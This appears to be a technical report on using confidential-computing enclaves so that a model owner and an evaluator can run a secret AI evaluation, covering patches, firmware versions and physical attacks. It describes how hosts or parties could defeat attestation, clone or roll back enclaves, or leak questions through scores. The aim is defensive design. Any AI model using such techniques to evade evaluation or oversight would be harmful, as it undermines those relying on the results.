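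*Verifier Governance* warns that customers may not be fully protected from a cloud provider that runs the verifier and acts maliciously. It suggests a separate verifier isolated from the provider, a decentralised one, or continuous monitoring and auditing of the provider's service. Monitoring is the weakest option for the evaluator, because it may reveal a false verdict only after the questions have leaked. A simple form of separation is for the evaluator to run its own verifier, and SRAS is one way to decentralise.

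### Records and disputes

Two parties can keep a tamper-evident record without help by chaining hashes, as a chip does for a launch measurement. They add each event, such as a policy change or a completed run, to the chain and both sign the result. With the toy hash from the first position (the last two digits of $7s + b$), three events numbered 5, 8 and 3 give the hashes 5, 43 and 4. If the model owner deletes the 8, the chain ends at 38, which doesn't match the 4 both parties signed.

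This protects each party from the other, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the two collude. Suppose event 8 was a run in which the model did badly. The model owner wants the run forgotten, and the evaluator wants to be hired again. They can sign a new history that ends in 38, and it will look normal. A regulator who had received the 4 when they first signed it would notice the change.

Signed records settle many factual disputes, such as whether the model owner accepted E2 or which weights M loaded. They can't show whether a question was fair, or who should pay for a failed run. Software can apply a rule the parties wrote beforehand, such as allowing one repeat after a crash. For anything they did not foresee, the parties need an arbitrator or a court. Either will want evidence it can check without having taken part.

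### Convincing people who were not there

Ordinary mutual attestation leaves little evidence of that kind. Anyone can check the chip's signature, but the signed report describes M or E, not the score. The score arrives over a TLS connection whose keys the recipient also holds. The model owner could therefore have forged its copy of the message, so it proves nothing to a regulator.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes certificates that can still be checked after the computation ends. The system, from Nokia Bell Labs, runs a controller in an SGX enclave and the heavy computing in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU.

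1. When the controller starts, it creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its evidence.
2. The owner of a model, dataset or program attests the controller, then uploads the item and the code that will measure it.
3. The virtual machine runs that code without network access and returns hashes of the code, the inputs and the outputs.
4. The controller signs these hashes together with hashes of the service's own software and its dependencies. It also records the estimated energy use and information about where the machine was.
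5. An outsider checks the controller's evidence, takes the public key from it, verifies the signature, and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

The enclave is no longer needed after step 4, because step 5 requires only the public key. In one test, Akkus and Rimac certified the GPQA benchmark score of a small public language model with 135 million parameters. The run took about 65 minutes and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate.

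E could sign its score in a similar way, along with hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring code. CACTEE would need changes first, because it is designed for one owner to upload everything, whereas M and E have two owners with separate secrets. It also requires the measuring code to be public. If E's scoring code is secret, an outsider sees only its hash and needs a trusted reviewer to say what the code does.

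Akkus and Rimac also exclude physical attacks and assume that the service provider and the owner of the certified item don't collude. This is a strong assumption when one company is both. Their prototype runs in Microsoft's cloud and uses Microsoft's attestation service, so it has the weakness the Consortium warns about. Some regulators could not accept such evidence. According to MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping* (2026), selected requirements in FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services, call for evidence independent of the cloud provider.

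Even a perfect certificate describes only one run. Trask and colleagues cite research that found a leading AI developer tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the best result. A developer could likewise certify many runs and discard the certificates that show bad results. A regulator could demand a fresh run by supplying a nonce for the certificate to include, but that would not reveal earlier practice runs. Outsiders need a record that includes every run and that the two parties cannot rewrite, even together.

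Most members of the public will never compare hashes, so they have to rely on an institution to do it. SRAS allows for this with an optional independent third party, which reviews the relying-party enclave, publishes its measurement and keeps a public certificate for the key that signs the verdicts.

The institution's independence matters much more to someone who has to take its word than it does to M and E. OpenMined, whose software ran the Gemini pilot, thanks Google among others for early funding and support. An evaluator can tolerate this because it can read the open-source code itself, but someone relying on OpenMined's word would have more reason to care.

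### Trials with and without outsiders

The Gemini pilot does not settle whether two parties need a neutral verifier, because Google's services checked the evidence and nobody published a score for outsiders to examine. It would be useful to run the same evaluation twice, once with each party checking all the evidence itself and once with vendors' services checking it. A separate team would play a dishonest host, a dishonest verifier and a dishonest participant, and the organisers would count the leaks and the hours of staff time. If the parties' own checks stopped as many attacks as the vendors' services without taking too much staff time, two parties could do without a neutral verifier. The trial would need GPUs whose evidence the parties can check directly, so for now they would probably have to run it on their own hardware.

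A separate trial should test what outsiders can detect. Regulators who took no part in the evaluations would receive certificates from perhaps twenty of them, including staged frauds such as a substituted model, an absurdly easy test, and a bad run that both parties had agreed to hide. One group would see only the certificates, another would also see a log kept by someone outside the two parties, and a third would also see a neutral auditor's report. Regulators who know the hash of the real model should be able to detect a substitute from the certificates. Those without the log will probably miss the hidden runs, and those without the auditor's report will probably miss the easy test.

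## What happens when software must be patched during the agreement

An accepted measurement ties the agreement to one exact version of a program, but people may still find flaws in that version. If a serious flaw is found halfway through an evaluation, refusing the patch leaves M or E running with a publicly known vulnerability. Accepting the patch without review may let in code that leaks the weights or the questions, and a party could use the urgency of a security fix to rush such a change through. OpenMined lists organisations updating their software at different times among the practical problems it has worked on.

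### A library fix on day five

Suppose the evaluation lasts ten days and E asks M 100 questions a day. E reads M's answers with a public software library. On the evening of day five, the library's maintainers announce that a specially crafted answer can take control of the program reading it, and they publish a corrected version.

The flaw mainly threatens the evaluator. M produces the answers, so a dishonest model owner could use an answer to exploit the flaw, take over E, copy the questions and raise the score. Under any rule that needs both signatures, the model owner must approve the fix before it can be used. Even an honest model owner has reason to hesitate, because the new E might do something else with M's answers.

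How much work the fix causes depends on where the parties keep the accepted measurements:

| Where the list is | Programs to rebuild | Who approves again | What restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the compartments (MAGE) | E and M | Both owners | E and M |
| In a joint policy fixed before launch (2cVM) | E | Both owners | The whole virtual machine |
| With a coordinator | E | Whoever the coordinator's rules name | E, and M to fetch a new certificate |

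Under MAGE, an evaluator that can rebuild M should be able to confirm quickly that only the shared segment has changed.

In 2cVM, the restart erases the weights and the questions, so both parties have to upload everything again. The table assumes they have added hashes of the code to the manifest. Otherwise, the evaluator could upload the patched E under the old manifest without the model owner's approval. That makes patching easy, but the same gap also allows a false M to be uploaded.

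A 2cVM run also gives no result unless it finishes, so stopping on day five would waste five days. The parties could plan ten one-day runs instead. Each would end with a score from 0 to 100, so a program that hides secrets in the scores could leak about 67 bits (only about eight characters of text) instead of 6.7.

### Which results still count

The results from the first five days depend on what the flaw could have done, not on where the list is kept.

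The flaw existed before anyone announced it, so a crafted answer could have taken over E at any time since the first day. A compromised E could have changed its saved answers as well as its scores, so having the patched E score the saved answers again is not enough. That would have worked, without involving M, if the library had only misread some answers.

The parties can prepare for this by having E send an encrypted copy of each raw answer to write-once storage before the library reads the answer. A crafted answer would then be on record before it could do harm. After the patch, the new E could search the 500 stored answers for the attack and, if it found none, score them again. Without such a record, careful parties would repeat the first five days with fresh questions, since the old ones might have leaked.

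Even an honest M may answer differently when a question is repeated. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system in which a client and the owner of a small private add-on to a public language model each check the machine before releasing their secrets. Li, Ma and Yan ran 400 test dialogues through the model directly and through the protected service on the same virtual machine, and the outputs were identical. When they compared a GPU with the TDX processor, only 310 of the 400 outputs matched, although the share of correct answers differed by two percentage points. The parties should therefore repeat questions on the same type of hardware, and should not treat every changed answer as a sign that somebody switched the model.

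### Four rules for accepting a patch

| Rule | Likely delay | Who can block the patch | What could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and relaunch | As long as a new agreement takes | Either party | Only what both have approved |
| Both approve each new measurement | As long as the review takes | Either party | Whatever the reviewers miss |
| Minimum security version with the supplier's signature | Minutes | Nobody | Anything the supplier signs |
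| Classes of change agreed in advance | Minutes or hours | Nobody, if the patch fits the class | Bad code that fits the class |

Stopping and relaunching is the simplest rule, because nobody has to work out how old and new versions interact. But small flaws are found often, and a party that expects a bad score could use one as an excuse to stop. The parties should decide beforehand which flaws warrant a stop, for instance those above a certain severity rating in a public database.

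If both parties must approve each new measurement, as with the code that Trask and colleagues run in PySyft, the delay depends on how much of the source they can read. A model owner with E's source can review the few changed lines and rebuild the program. If the source is secret, the reviewer has to return to check the patch. The evaluation should pause in the meantime, despite the delay, because continuing would expose the questions to a published attack.

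MarbleRun lets an authorised user raise the minimum security version of a program. If the manifest accepts version 3 upwards and the user uploads a file raising the minimum to 5, the Coordinator will no longer start versions 3 and 4. According to Edgeless Systems, the Coordinator rejects the file if it changes anything except the number. Patching this way is fast, but it doesn't suit rivals because the other party has no say over what the supplier signs.

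Raising a minimum to retire old versions is much safer, because it can only shrink the set of programs that may start. Deleting an exact measurement has the same effect. The parties could therefore let either of them remove a version alone but require both signatures to add one. A party could abuse this right to stop the evaluation, but not to introduce a leak.

A class of change is a description, written by the parties before launch, of which patches are acceptable. For E's library, the class might require that nothing in E changes except the named library, and that the library's maintainers have published the new version. If the model owner can rebuild E, it does so with the new library and compares measurements. Both parties then trust the maintainers, who at least have no stake in the score.

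When E's source is secret, the model owner needs another way to confirm that only the library changed. *Attestable Audit* combines its automated audits with an attestable build, an earlier idea in which a publicly inspectable enclave compiles the secret source. The enclave then signs a certificate containing

$$(h_S,\ h_{\mathrm{conf}},\ m)$$

where $h_S$ is a hash of the source, $h_{\mathrm{conf}}$ a hash of the build settings, and $m$ the measurement of the finished program. For the patched E, $h_S$ should be the same as before. If the library's version is one of the build settings and the evaluator reveals those settings, the model owner can see that nothing else in them has changed, and never has to see the scoring code.

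This check misses any library that E loads from its surroundings at runtime, because such a library can change without changing $m$. The evidence therefore has to cover the image around E too. That image should also be read-only, because a file can otherwise be replaced after it is checked. When Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a file just after a program had checked it, a loader that reopened the file by name used the replacement, while one that kept the bytes it had checked did not.

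*SUIT Manifest Extensions for Multiple Trust Domains* (Moran and Takayama, 2024) describes a format that could express some of these classes. The IETF draft is for devices that take software from suppliers who distrust one another, and it lets each supplier's signature count only for particular components. For E, the maintainers' signature could be enough for the library, while the scoring code would need both owners' signatures. The format controls who may sign a component, but the parties would still have to compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

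M and E will probably need to use a class for public libraries and require approval from both owners for anything either of them wrote.

### Accepting old and new versions together

The usual industry advice is to let versions overlap. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends adding the new measurement to the verifier's policy before deployment begins and accepting both versions during the rollout. If the rollout succeeds, the old measurement is removed from the policy. If it fails, the new measurement is removed and the operator restores the old version.

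The advice is for services with many nearly identical copies, which operators usually update a few at a time. If the policy accepted only the new version, copies still waiting for the update would fail attestation and customers would see errors. The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends this approach to avoid such failures but does not require it.

A rolling update, which accepts both the old and new measurements for a time and allows a rollback, is a poor fit for M and E. There is one copy of each, and an evaluation can stop for an hour without much harm. During the overlap, whoever runs the machines could choose to start the vulnerable E, and whoever was entitled to declare the rollout a failure could restore it permanently. Rivals should remove the old measurement before they add the new one. They can test the patched E on mock questions first, which makes them less likely to need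 a rollback.

Li and colleagues sketch a more suitable way to switch instances but leave it as future work. Both owners approve a new manifest, and each releases its key once the new instance has passed attestation. The owners then end the old instance's authorisation, taking account of its unfinished requests. With an urgent flaw like the one in E's library, the old E should not finish any of those requests, because the next answer it reads could exploit the flaw.

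### What an update does to running compartments

Changing the policy doesn't stop a program that has already started. After an update in MarbleRun, the Coordinator blocks old versions from starting and gives compartments new certificates when they next start. Compartments that are already running keep working and can still authenticate one another until somebody restarts them. Edgeless Systems tells users who need to enforce an update to kill the running programs. Otherwise, the old E could still be querying M on day ten after both owners approved the patched version on day five.

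Contrast separates versions more strictly, because compartments that start under different manifests reject each other's certificates. Edgeless Systems explains that this protects the updated parts of a deployment from older parts that an attacker may already control. But Contrast fetches certificates only when a compartment starts, so here too the old M and E can keep working together until the operator restarts them. A restarted E would reject the old M, so the model owner also has to restart M and reload the weights, even though M's code is unchanged.

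In both systems the host carries out the restart. A host working with the model owner could leave the old E running, and the evaluator can't take back questions that E already holds. The evaluator can limit the damage by releasing 100 questions each morning, and only after E has produced fresh evidence. On day six the evaluator would send the next batch only to the patched E. The old E could then leak at most the 500 questions it had already received, or fewer if its code deletes each batch after scoring.

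The parties can also rule out updates altogether. Edgeless Systems' *Immutable deployments with Contrast* describes doing this by deleting the workload owners' keys from the manifest before setting it for the first time. The holder of a recovery key could still force a change if it can reach the Coordinator's stored configuration, so the recovery keys must be deleted too. Without them, nobody can recover the Coordinator after a restart or reopen its encrypted storage. To confirm that a deployment is immutable, each party checks that no manifest in its history contained either kind of key. Immutability suits a run of a few hours. In the ten-day case, the parties would have to stop and relaunch the workload to fix the library.

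### Passing stored secrets to the new version

A patched E may need data that the old E saved, such as the record of answers. An SGX enclave can seal data, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives for that enclave. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for deriving the key. The key can depend on the enclave's exact measurement, so that no other program, including the patched version, can decrypt the data. Or it can depend on the developer's signing key, so that any enclave from the same developer on the same machine can decrypt it.

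The second option, sealing to the developer's key, is dangerous when the two parties are rivals. If M sealed a log of test questions this way, the model owner could later sign a small program that opens the log and prints it. Neither compartment should seal the other party's secrets to its own developer's key.

A coordinator can hold the storage key instead. After a full manifest update, MarbleRun keeps symmetric keys and user-supplied secrets whose definitions have not changed, so the patched E can receive the key that the old E used.

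The old version can also hand its key to the new one directly. Messadi, Gerber and colleagues (2025), in *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services*, do this in Naboris, a system for services that run as several identical copies so that they survive if some fail or turn malicious. Naboris replaces the copies one at a time on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects an attack:

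1. The copies agree on a new value for a shared counter, which determines the copy to replace. The others stop accepting messages from it.
2. The old copy saves its state to an encrypted disk. The host starts a new confidential virtual machine and puts the counter value in its host-data field.
3. The new machine sends its evidence to the other copies. They check the measurement and the counter value, and then let it join. The old machine can't pass this check, because nobody can change host data after launch.
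4. The new machine asks the old one for the disk key. The old one checks the new machine's evidence, sends the key and has itself shut down.

To install a patch, an administrator sends the new measurement to all the copies as a command, so that they all start checking for it at the same point. A replacement took about 64 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for an older system without confidential machines. The service ran at normal speed during replacements, apart from short drops when the copies changed leader.

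Naboris proves that an upgrade took place but leaves the choice of patch to the administrator. M and E would need both owners to sign the upgrade command. They could also do without a separate counter if the host-data field already contains a hash of their joint policy, because a version number in the policy would change the hash with every update.

The handover is riskier for M and E than for Naboris. If an old copy in Naboris is faulty, the new one can get its state from the other copies, but E has no other copies. An attacker who had used the library flaw to take over the old E could pass false scores to the patched E along with the disk key, so the patched E should start empty and work from the outside record of raw answers.

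### Old policies and second copies

PALAEMON's counter stops a host from restarting a coordinator with an old policy. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes this kind of attack with a program that starts in state $s_0$, receives two inputs, and saves its state after each:

$$s_1 = f(s_0, i_1), \qquad s_2 = f(s_1, i_2)$$

Suppose the program is a coordinator, $i_1$ is the owners' instruction to remove the old E from the policy, and $i_2$ is a request from the old E to join. In state $s_1$, the coordinator refuses the request. But if the host restarts the coordinator after $i_1$ and gives it the saved copy of $s_0$, whose encryption and signatures are still valid, the coordinator computes $f(s_0, i_2)$ and lets the vulnerable old E join.

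The host can get the same result by cloning, without restoring anything. It starts two coordinators from $s_0$, sends the removal to one, and sends the old E to the other.

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used hardware counters that prevented the host from restoring old data. Seven saved no data, so the host had nothing to restore, but it could still run two copies and show different users different things. Keeping everything in memory therefore protects M and E from the restoration of old data but not from cloning.

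*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, defends against old data being restored by using an append-only ledger. Several small enclaves, called endorsers, keep the end of the ledger in memory and have no command to revert it. When a program restarts, it sends a nonce, and a majority of the endorsers must sign the nonce together with the latest entry, which an old state would not match.

Two parties could build a simple version of this protection with their own computers. Each computer would store the hash of the newest policy and sign it together with a nonce whenever a compartment restarts, and the compartment would require both signatures. The host could not restore an old policy unless both parties helped. This is useful when compartments restart unattended, such as overnight. It is unnecessary if the parties release their keys by hand at every restart, because they already compare the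 policy hash then.

Preventing cloning requires someone to track which copy of an enclave is the real one. Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues do this in *Pallas and Aegis* for groups of machines that vote on a shared record. When an enclave restarts, it creates a fresh nonce and asks to rejoin the group under that nonce. The group accepts only the first request from each machine in a session, and the new enclave can't vote until the next session begins, so two copies never vote in the same session.

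M and E can keep a similar register with one entry each. Messadi and colleagues point out that AMD's processor gives every launched virtual machine a unique report identifier. The evaluator could record the identifier of the E that received the questions and send it to the model owner. The model owner's M would refuse any other copy of E, including an old one that the host had left running. A dishonest model owner could ignore the identifier, so the evaluator still needs to release its questions in batches.

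### Upgrades without a fresh human review

Reviewing every patch by hand is slow, so some designers have tried to automate it. *Trust and Verify*, a 2025 paper by Birgersson, Artho and Balliu of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, presents a system that installs an upgrade only if the new code is proved to meet a specification. The measured part of the enclave contains the specification, which states what each function must do, and Dafny, an open-source tool that checks whether code meets it. The code that implements the functions is loaded later as data. If Dafny can't prove that a new version meets the specification, the previous version stays in use. Upgrades don't change the enclave's measurement, so users don't have to approve it again.

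One test replaced a sorting method with a different one, and Dafny accepted the change. Another test altered a vote-counting function so that exactly half the votes would count as a majority. Dafny rejected that change, although it added only one character.

The proofs are slow but not impractical. Dafny verified 747 of 771 sample files inside the enclave in an average of 168 seconds each, compared with about 2 seconds outside. Birgersson and colleagues attribute the delay to Dafny's memory needs. The verified functions took about 50 percent longer to run inside the enclave.

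E's scoring function would suit this method well. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the specification could require the score

$$s = \lfloor 100\,c/n \rfloor$$

which leaves the evaluator no freedom in choosing the number. A looser specification, such as any whole number from 0 to 100, would let a patched E hide information in the score and still pass.

The library on day five is a harder case, because Dafny can verify it only if somebody has written it in Dafny's language. The prototype also assumes that another program has removed any illegal statements from the code that a malicious developer submits. Fixing a flaw in Dafny or the specification would change the measured part, which people would then have to review again. Birgersson and colleagues accept that the host could restore an older version of the code, but argue that this version would only be slower, since it also passed the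 proof. That holds for the properties in the specification, but a security hole that the specification doesn't mention would come back with the old code.

Automated audits like those in *Attestable Audit* cover more kinds of code but give weaker assurance. A developer can also run many audits on a patch and show only the favorable results. The parties should therefore name the exact audit tools and settings in the policy, and reject a patch if its report was produced with different ones.

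*duet* (Akkus and Rimac, 2024) instead records every change. An SGX enclave called the controller starts a confidential virtual machine and holds the only login key, so the service's owner must go through the controller to administer the machine. The controller logs every command and its output. Before accepting update commands, it stops the long-running processes that the owner started, so that a command cannot copy their memory. Users can read the log before trusting the machine with anything more.

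For the library fix, the log would show one command installing a named package, which the model owner could check in a minute. But the evaluator can issue commands without anyone's permission, so the model owner should read the log before each batch and stop if it contains an unexpected entry. Akkus and Rimac also assume that the service's code is public. If the evaluator's scoring code is secret, the model owner can see from the log that something was installed but not what it does.

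### Refusal, deadlock and expiry

The parties need to decide in advance what happens if one of them rejects a patch or doesn't reply. If the evaluation continues unpatched, the party that can exploit the flaw benefits from staying silent. If it ends at once and the scores are lost, a party that fears a bad result has a reason to refuse the patch.

A pause with a deadline avoids the worst problems of both approaches. E might stop for up to 48 hours. If the pause reaches that limit, the agreement ends and both parties receive the scores for the completed batches, marked as coming from the flawed version. Neither party should see any scores before then, because it could judge the patch by whether the evaluation was going in its favor. A limit on the number of optional patches would keep either party from using up the ten days with reviews.

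The parties may also disagree about whether a patch fits a class they agreed on. They can name someone to settle only that question, with no power to approve anything outside the class.

Shorter agreements make all of this less important. If urgent fixes for E's software arrived at random about once every 60 days, the chance of at least one during a ten-day agreement would be

$$1 - e^{-10/60} \approx 15\%$$

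and less than 2 percent during a one-day agreement. Ten one-day agreements in a row face the same total risk, but a patch would interrupt only one of them, and the parties could put the new measurement in the next morning's policy. This works best if they can approve a routine policy in minutes.

### Replaying a year of patches

The choice between the four rules depends largely on what real patches look like, which researchers could study without any secret data. They could build a realistic M and E and collect every security fix the software needed over the past year. A third team would hide leaks in some of the patches, and two teams with opposed interests would handle each patch under each rule. The researchers would record how many fixes touched only public libraries, how long approval took, and how soon attackers had a working exploit.

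If most urgent fixes were confined to public libraries and the automatic checks stopped the planted leaks, classes of fixes agreed in advance would be the best default. If many fixes required changes to the owners' own code, both owners would have to approve most of them. If approval regularly took longer than attackers needed to exploit a flaw, the parties would do better to stop at once and rely on short agreements. The same trial could include Li and colleagues' proposed test of whether every request before and after a switch reaches the model and policy the parties approved for it.

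## What happens when firmware or the chip's signature fails

When the library flaw appeared on day five, the evaluator could build a patched E and the model owner could check it. They can't patch and check firmware this way. Firmware is the low-level code that isolates enclaves and helps sign their evidence, and AMD and Intel write it. Trask and colleagues point out that its lowest layers are closed source, so nobody else can rebuild them. The chipmaker decides when a version is out of date, and on a public cloud the provider decides when to install the next one. The model owner and the evaluator can only choose which versions to accept.

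A firmware flaw can also do more damage than the library flaw, which endangered E. A firmware flaw may let the host forge evidence, and then none of the checks between M and E can be relied on.

### How the chips report their versions

AMD's evidence gives a separate security version for each of several components, including the boot loader, the SNP firmware and the microcode (the processor's internal instructions). The signing key depends on these numbers. In simplified form, with one component, the chip starts from a secret seed and derives a key for each version by hashing the key for the version above it:

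$$K_v = H(K_{v+1})$$

Firmware at version 27 receives $K_{27}$. It can compute $K_{26}$, but it would have to reverse the hash to get $K_{28}$. Evidence that verifies under version 28's key must therefore come from version 28 or later, provided the chip's seed remains secret. An attacker who extracted the seed could compute the key for any version, and the parties would have to exclude that chip.

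On Intel TDX, the evidence includes the version of the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that separates virtual machines from the host. The certificate that comes with the evidence lists the versions of other components. Intel publishes a signed file in which a verifier can look up the status of each combination of versions, such as up to date, out of date or revoked. AMD lists minimum versions in its security bulletins, and someone has to copy them into the policy. Both companies publish lists of revoked certificates.

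### Setting a minimum

If $v_i$ is the version of component $i$ and $f_i$ is the policy's minimum for it, a machine passes only if

$$v_i \geq f_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Suppose the minimum versions are 10 for the boot loader, 28 for the SNP firmware and 84 for the microcode. A machine with versions 12, 27 and 90 fails because its SNP firmware is too old, even though the other two components are newer than required. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, for example, describes a flaw that has its own minimum microcode version.

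The right minimum also depends on the processor. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives these values for one flaw:

| Server processors | Minimum SNP firmware version | Extra check | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29 | Mitigation bit 4 | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | None | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | None | 26 November 2025 |

A policy that applied the 9005's minimum to every machine would accept a 9004 with version 27, which has the flaw.

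A verifier can't always tell from version numbers whether a flaw has been fixed. For the flaw described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the verifier has to look for a "platform info" bit. On the 7003 series, AMD shipped the fix without changing the boot loader's version. The policy therefore needs to list required bits as well as minimum versions.

Severity scores are a poor guide to when the parties should act. AMD rated the routing flaw 5.9 out of 10, but Tom's Hardware reports that researchers used it, without physical access, to read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Parties who had agreed to stop only for scores above 7 would have continued. The parties should agree to stop for any flaw that lets the host forge evidence or read an enclave's memory, whatever its score.

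### Grace periods

When a chipmaker announces a flaw, the operator needs time to install the fix. The AMD fixes above came as updates to the server's start-up firmware, so the operator has to restart the host and every enclave on it. Many services therefore allow a grace period in which old versions still pass. Intel publishes its status file on two schedules, an early one for customers who want to enforce a fix quickly and a standard one that gives operators longer.

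In her 2026 post *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a fix is out. This rule would be harsh on a bank that runs payments in enclaves, but it suits M and E because they can wait. The evaluator should stop sending questions on the day of the announcement, and the grace period should only set how long the parties wait before ending the agreement.

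The parties can avoid many of these pauses by requiring recent firmware from the start. AMD released the routing fix for the 9004 on 15 December 2025 but didn't announce the flaw until 14 April 2026. For the flaw with the platform info bit, the gap was about eight months. If the policy required the newest firmware that had been out for at least 30 days at launch, an evaluation that began on a 9004 on 20 January 2026 would have had the routing fix, although neither party had heard of the flaw. Server manufacturers have to adapt AMD's release for their own machines, so the parties should ask the operator whether 30 days is realistic.

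### Who raises the minimum

As with software versions, either party should be able to raise the minimum firmware version alone, but lowering it should require both parties' signatures. A party that wanted to stall could demand a version the operator has not installed yet, so the parties should allow one party to raise the minimum alone only to versions that fix an announced flaw or meet the 30-day rule.

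Under MAGE, raising the minimum takes as much work as a software patch, because the number is part of both programs' code. With 2cVM, each owner can raise it on the computer that owner uses to check the evidence. With a coordinator, someone edits a number in the manifest. In all three cases, the evaluator can apply a higher minimum before it releases each day's questions.

Sometimes the parties cannot require a patched version because none exists. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD's November 2026 announcements, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable. The same month, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported new attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of which can forge attestation reports. Parties who planned to switch from one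 chipmaker to the other in an emergency would have had to check both sets of flaws first. If neither chipmaker's platform is safe, the parties should suspend the evaluation.

### What the chipmakers say about physical attacks

In 2025, TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM showed that attackers with physical access can defeat attestation on current server chips. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reported that physical access still threatened protected machines from both Intel and AMD, and let attackers forge evidence on TDX.

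The chipmakers say enclaves were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel repeats in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that they are out of scope, and Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists only "simple" physical protection among TDX's aims. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer. AMD has made at least one exception, fixing the flaw with the platform info bit as an extra precaution even though it also requires physical access.

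*TEE Anchor* argues that a full remedy needs new hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic as of 2026. Until that hardware exists, the evaluator cannot rely on any firmware minimum to show that M's chip is safe from the people in the same room.

### Where the machines stand and who guards them

The launch policy therefore needs to cover the building as well as the software. It could name the data centre, list the individual machines, and require two people from different employers to be present whenever somebody opens a rack. The operator would keep an access log and give both parties a copy.

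The guards should work for neither party. *Attestable Audit* suggests cloud providers as neutral hosts, because their data centres are hard for outsiders to enter or even find. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues that providers would not attack their own data centres because their reputations are at stake. That argument is weaker when the provider also owns the model, as Google did in the Gemini pilot.

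Ordinary evidence identifies a chip but does not show where it is. Someone who extracts the signing key from a machine at home can forge evidence for any program, but the chipmaker's certificate still ties that key to that machine's chip. If the policy lists only the chips in the guarded data centre, the forgery fails. The list should contain the chips' permanent identifiers, because their signing keys change with each firmware update.

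The parties still need somebody to confirm which chips are in the building. *TEE Anchor* compares its own method with several others:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit for M and E |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Covers only SEV-SNP, and AMD intends it for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or someone signing for it | Covers only SGX and TDX |
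| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Depends on how well that organisation guards them |
| The method in *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a software version of one | Adds another component that could have flaws |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a shared public register | Needs costly checks, such as visits by witnesses, and a majority vote |

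For a commercial evaluation, a certificate from the data centre's operator is probably enough. TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to each check and lets the operator withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

These certificates can become outdated before they expire. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a named owner controls a particular machine. The paper advises issuers to keep the validity period short, but Intel's tool sets it to five years by default. If an operator sold the machine in the second year, the statement would still be valid. For a ten-day evaluation, the parties should ask for a new statement that expires when the evaluation ends.

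*TEE Anchor* also assumes that nobody attacked the machine before it reached the data centre. If an attacker had already extracted a chip's key, the chip would still look normal on the approved list. The policy should therefore record where the operator bought the machines and require the operator to reset the machines' keys on arrival if the hardware allows it.

Firmware minimums are still necessary when the machine is guarded, because a malicious host could use the routing flaw or November's attacks through software alone.

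### Discounting earlier evidence

If the January evaluation had run on a 9004 with version 27, all the evidence would have passed, and the signatures would still verify today. But it has been publicly known since April 2026 that the host could have forged them.

The parties should keep the firmware versions and required bits with each session's evidence, so that they can sort old sessions when a chipmaker announces a flaw. Sessions that ran on patched firmware remain valid. For the others, the response depends on whether the host had a reason to cheat. The parties may decide to keep the score if a neutral company ran the machines, but if the model owner ran them, the evaluator should repeat the test with new questions, as after the library flaw.

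With physical attacks, version numbers can't separate good evidence from bad, so the parties must rely on the access log. Anyone holding a stolen signing key can also forge evidence for sessions dated before the theft. A nonce doesn't help an outsider detect this, since the forger can copy an old one. The parties can guard against it by giving a regulator or another outsider a hash of each session's evidence on the day it runs. Evidence that matches a hash from before the theft can't have been forged afterward.

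### When the parties are rival states

So far both parties have trusted the chipmaker. Suppose instead that the model owner is a company in one country and the evaluator is a government institute in a rival country, checking that the model complies with a treaty. If M runs on a chip from the model owner's country, the evaluator has to consider that the chipmaker might help the model owner.

Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid evidence for any measurement without having the chip. Requiring only a minimum firmware version makes matters worse, because the policy then automatically accepts whatever firmware the chipmaker signs next. She thinks relying only on chipmakers from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. Physical attacks are also a central concern, because the state under inspection owns the buildings. She considers most enclave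 weaknesses fixable with enough work, but calls the chipmakers' control of the keys her biggest open question.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a chip that both states can trust. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The case would erase the secret keys if anyone tried to open it, and all sides could inspect the design. Several states would have to sign each firmware update. The second processor could block the chip unless it received an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months.

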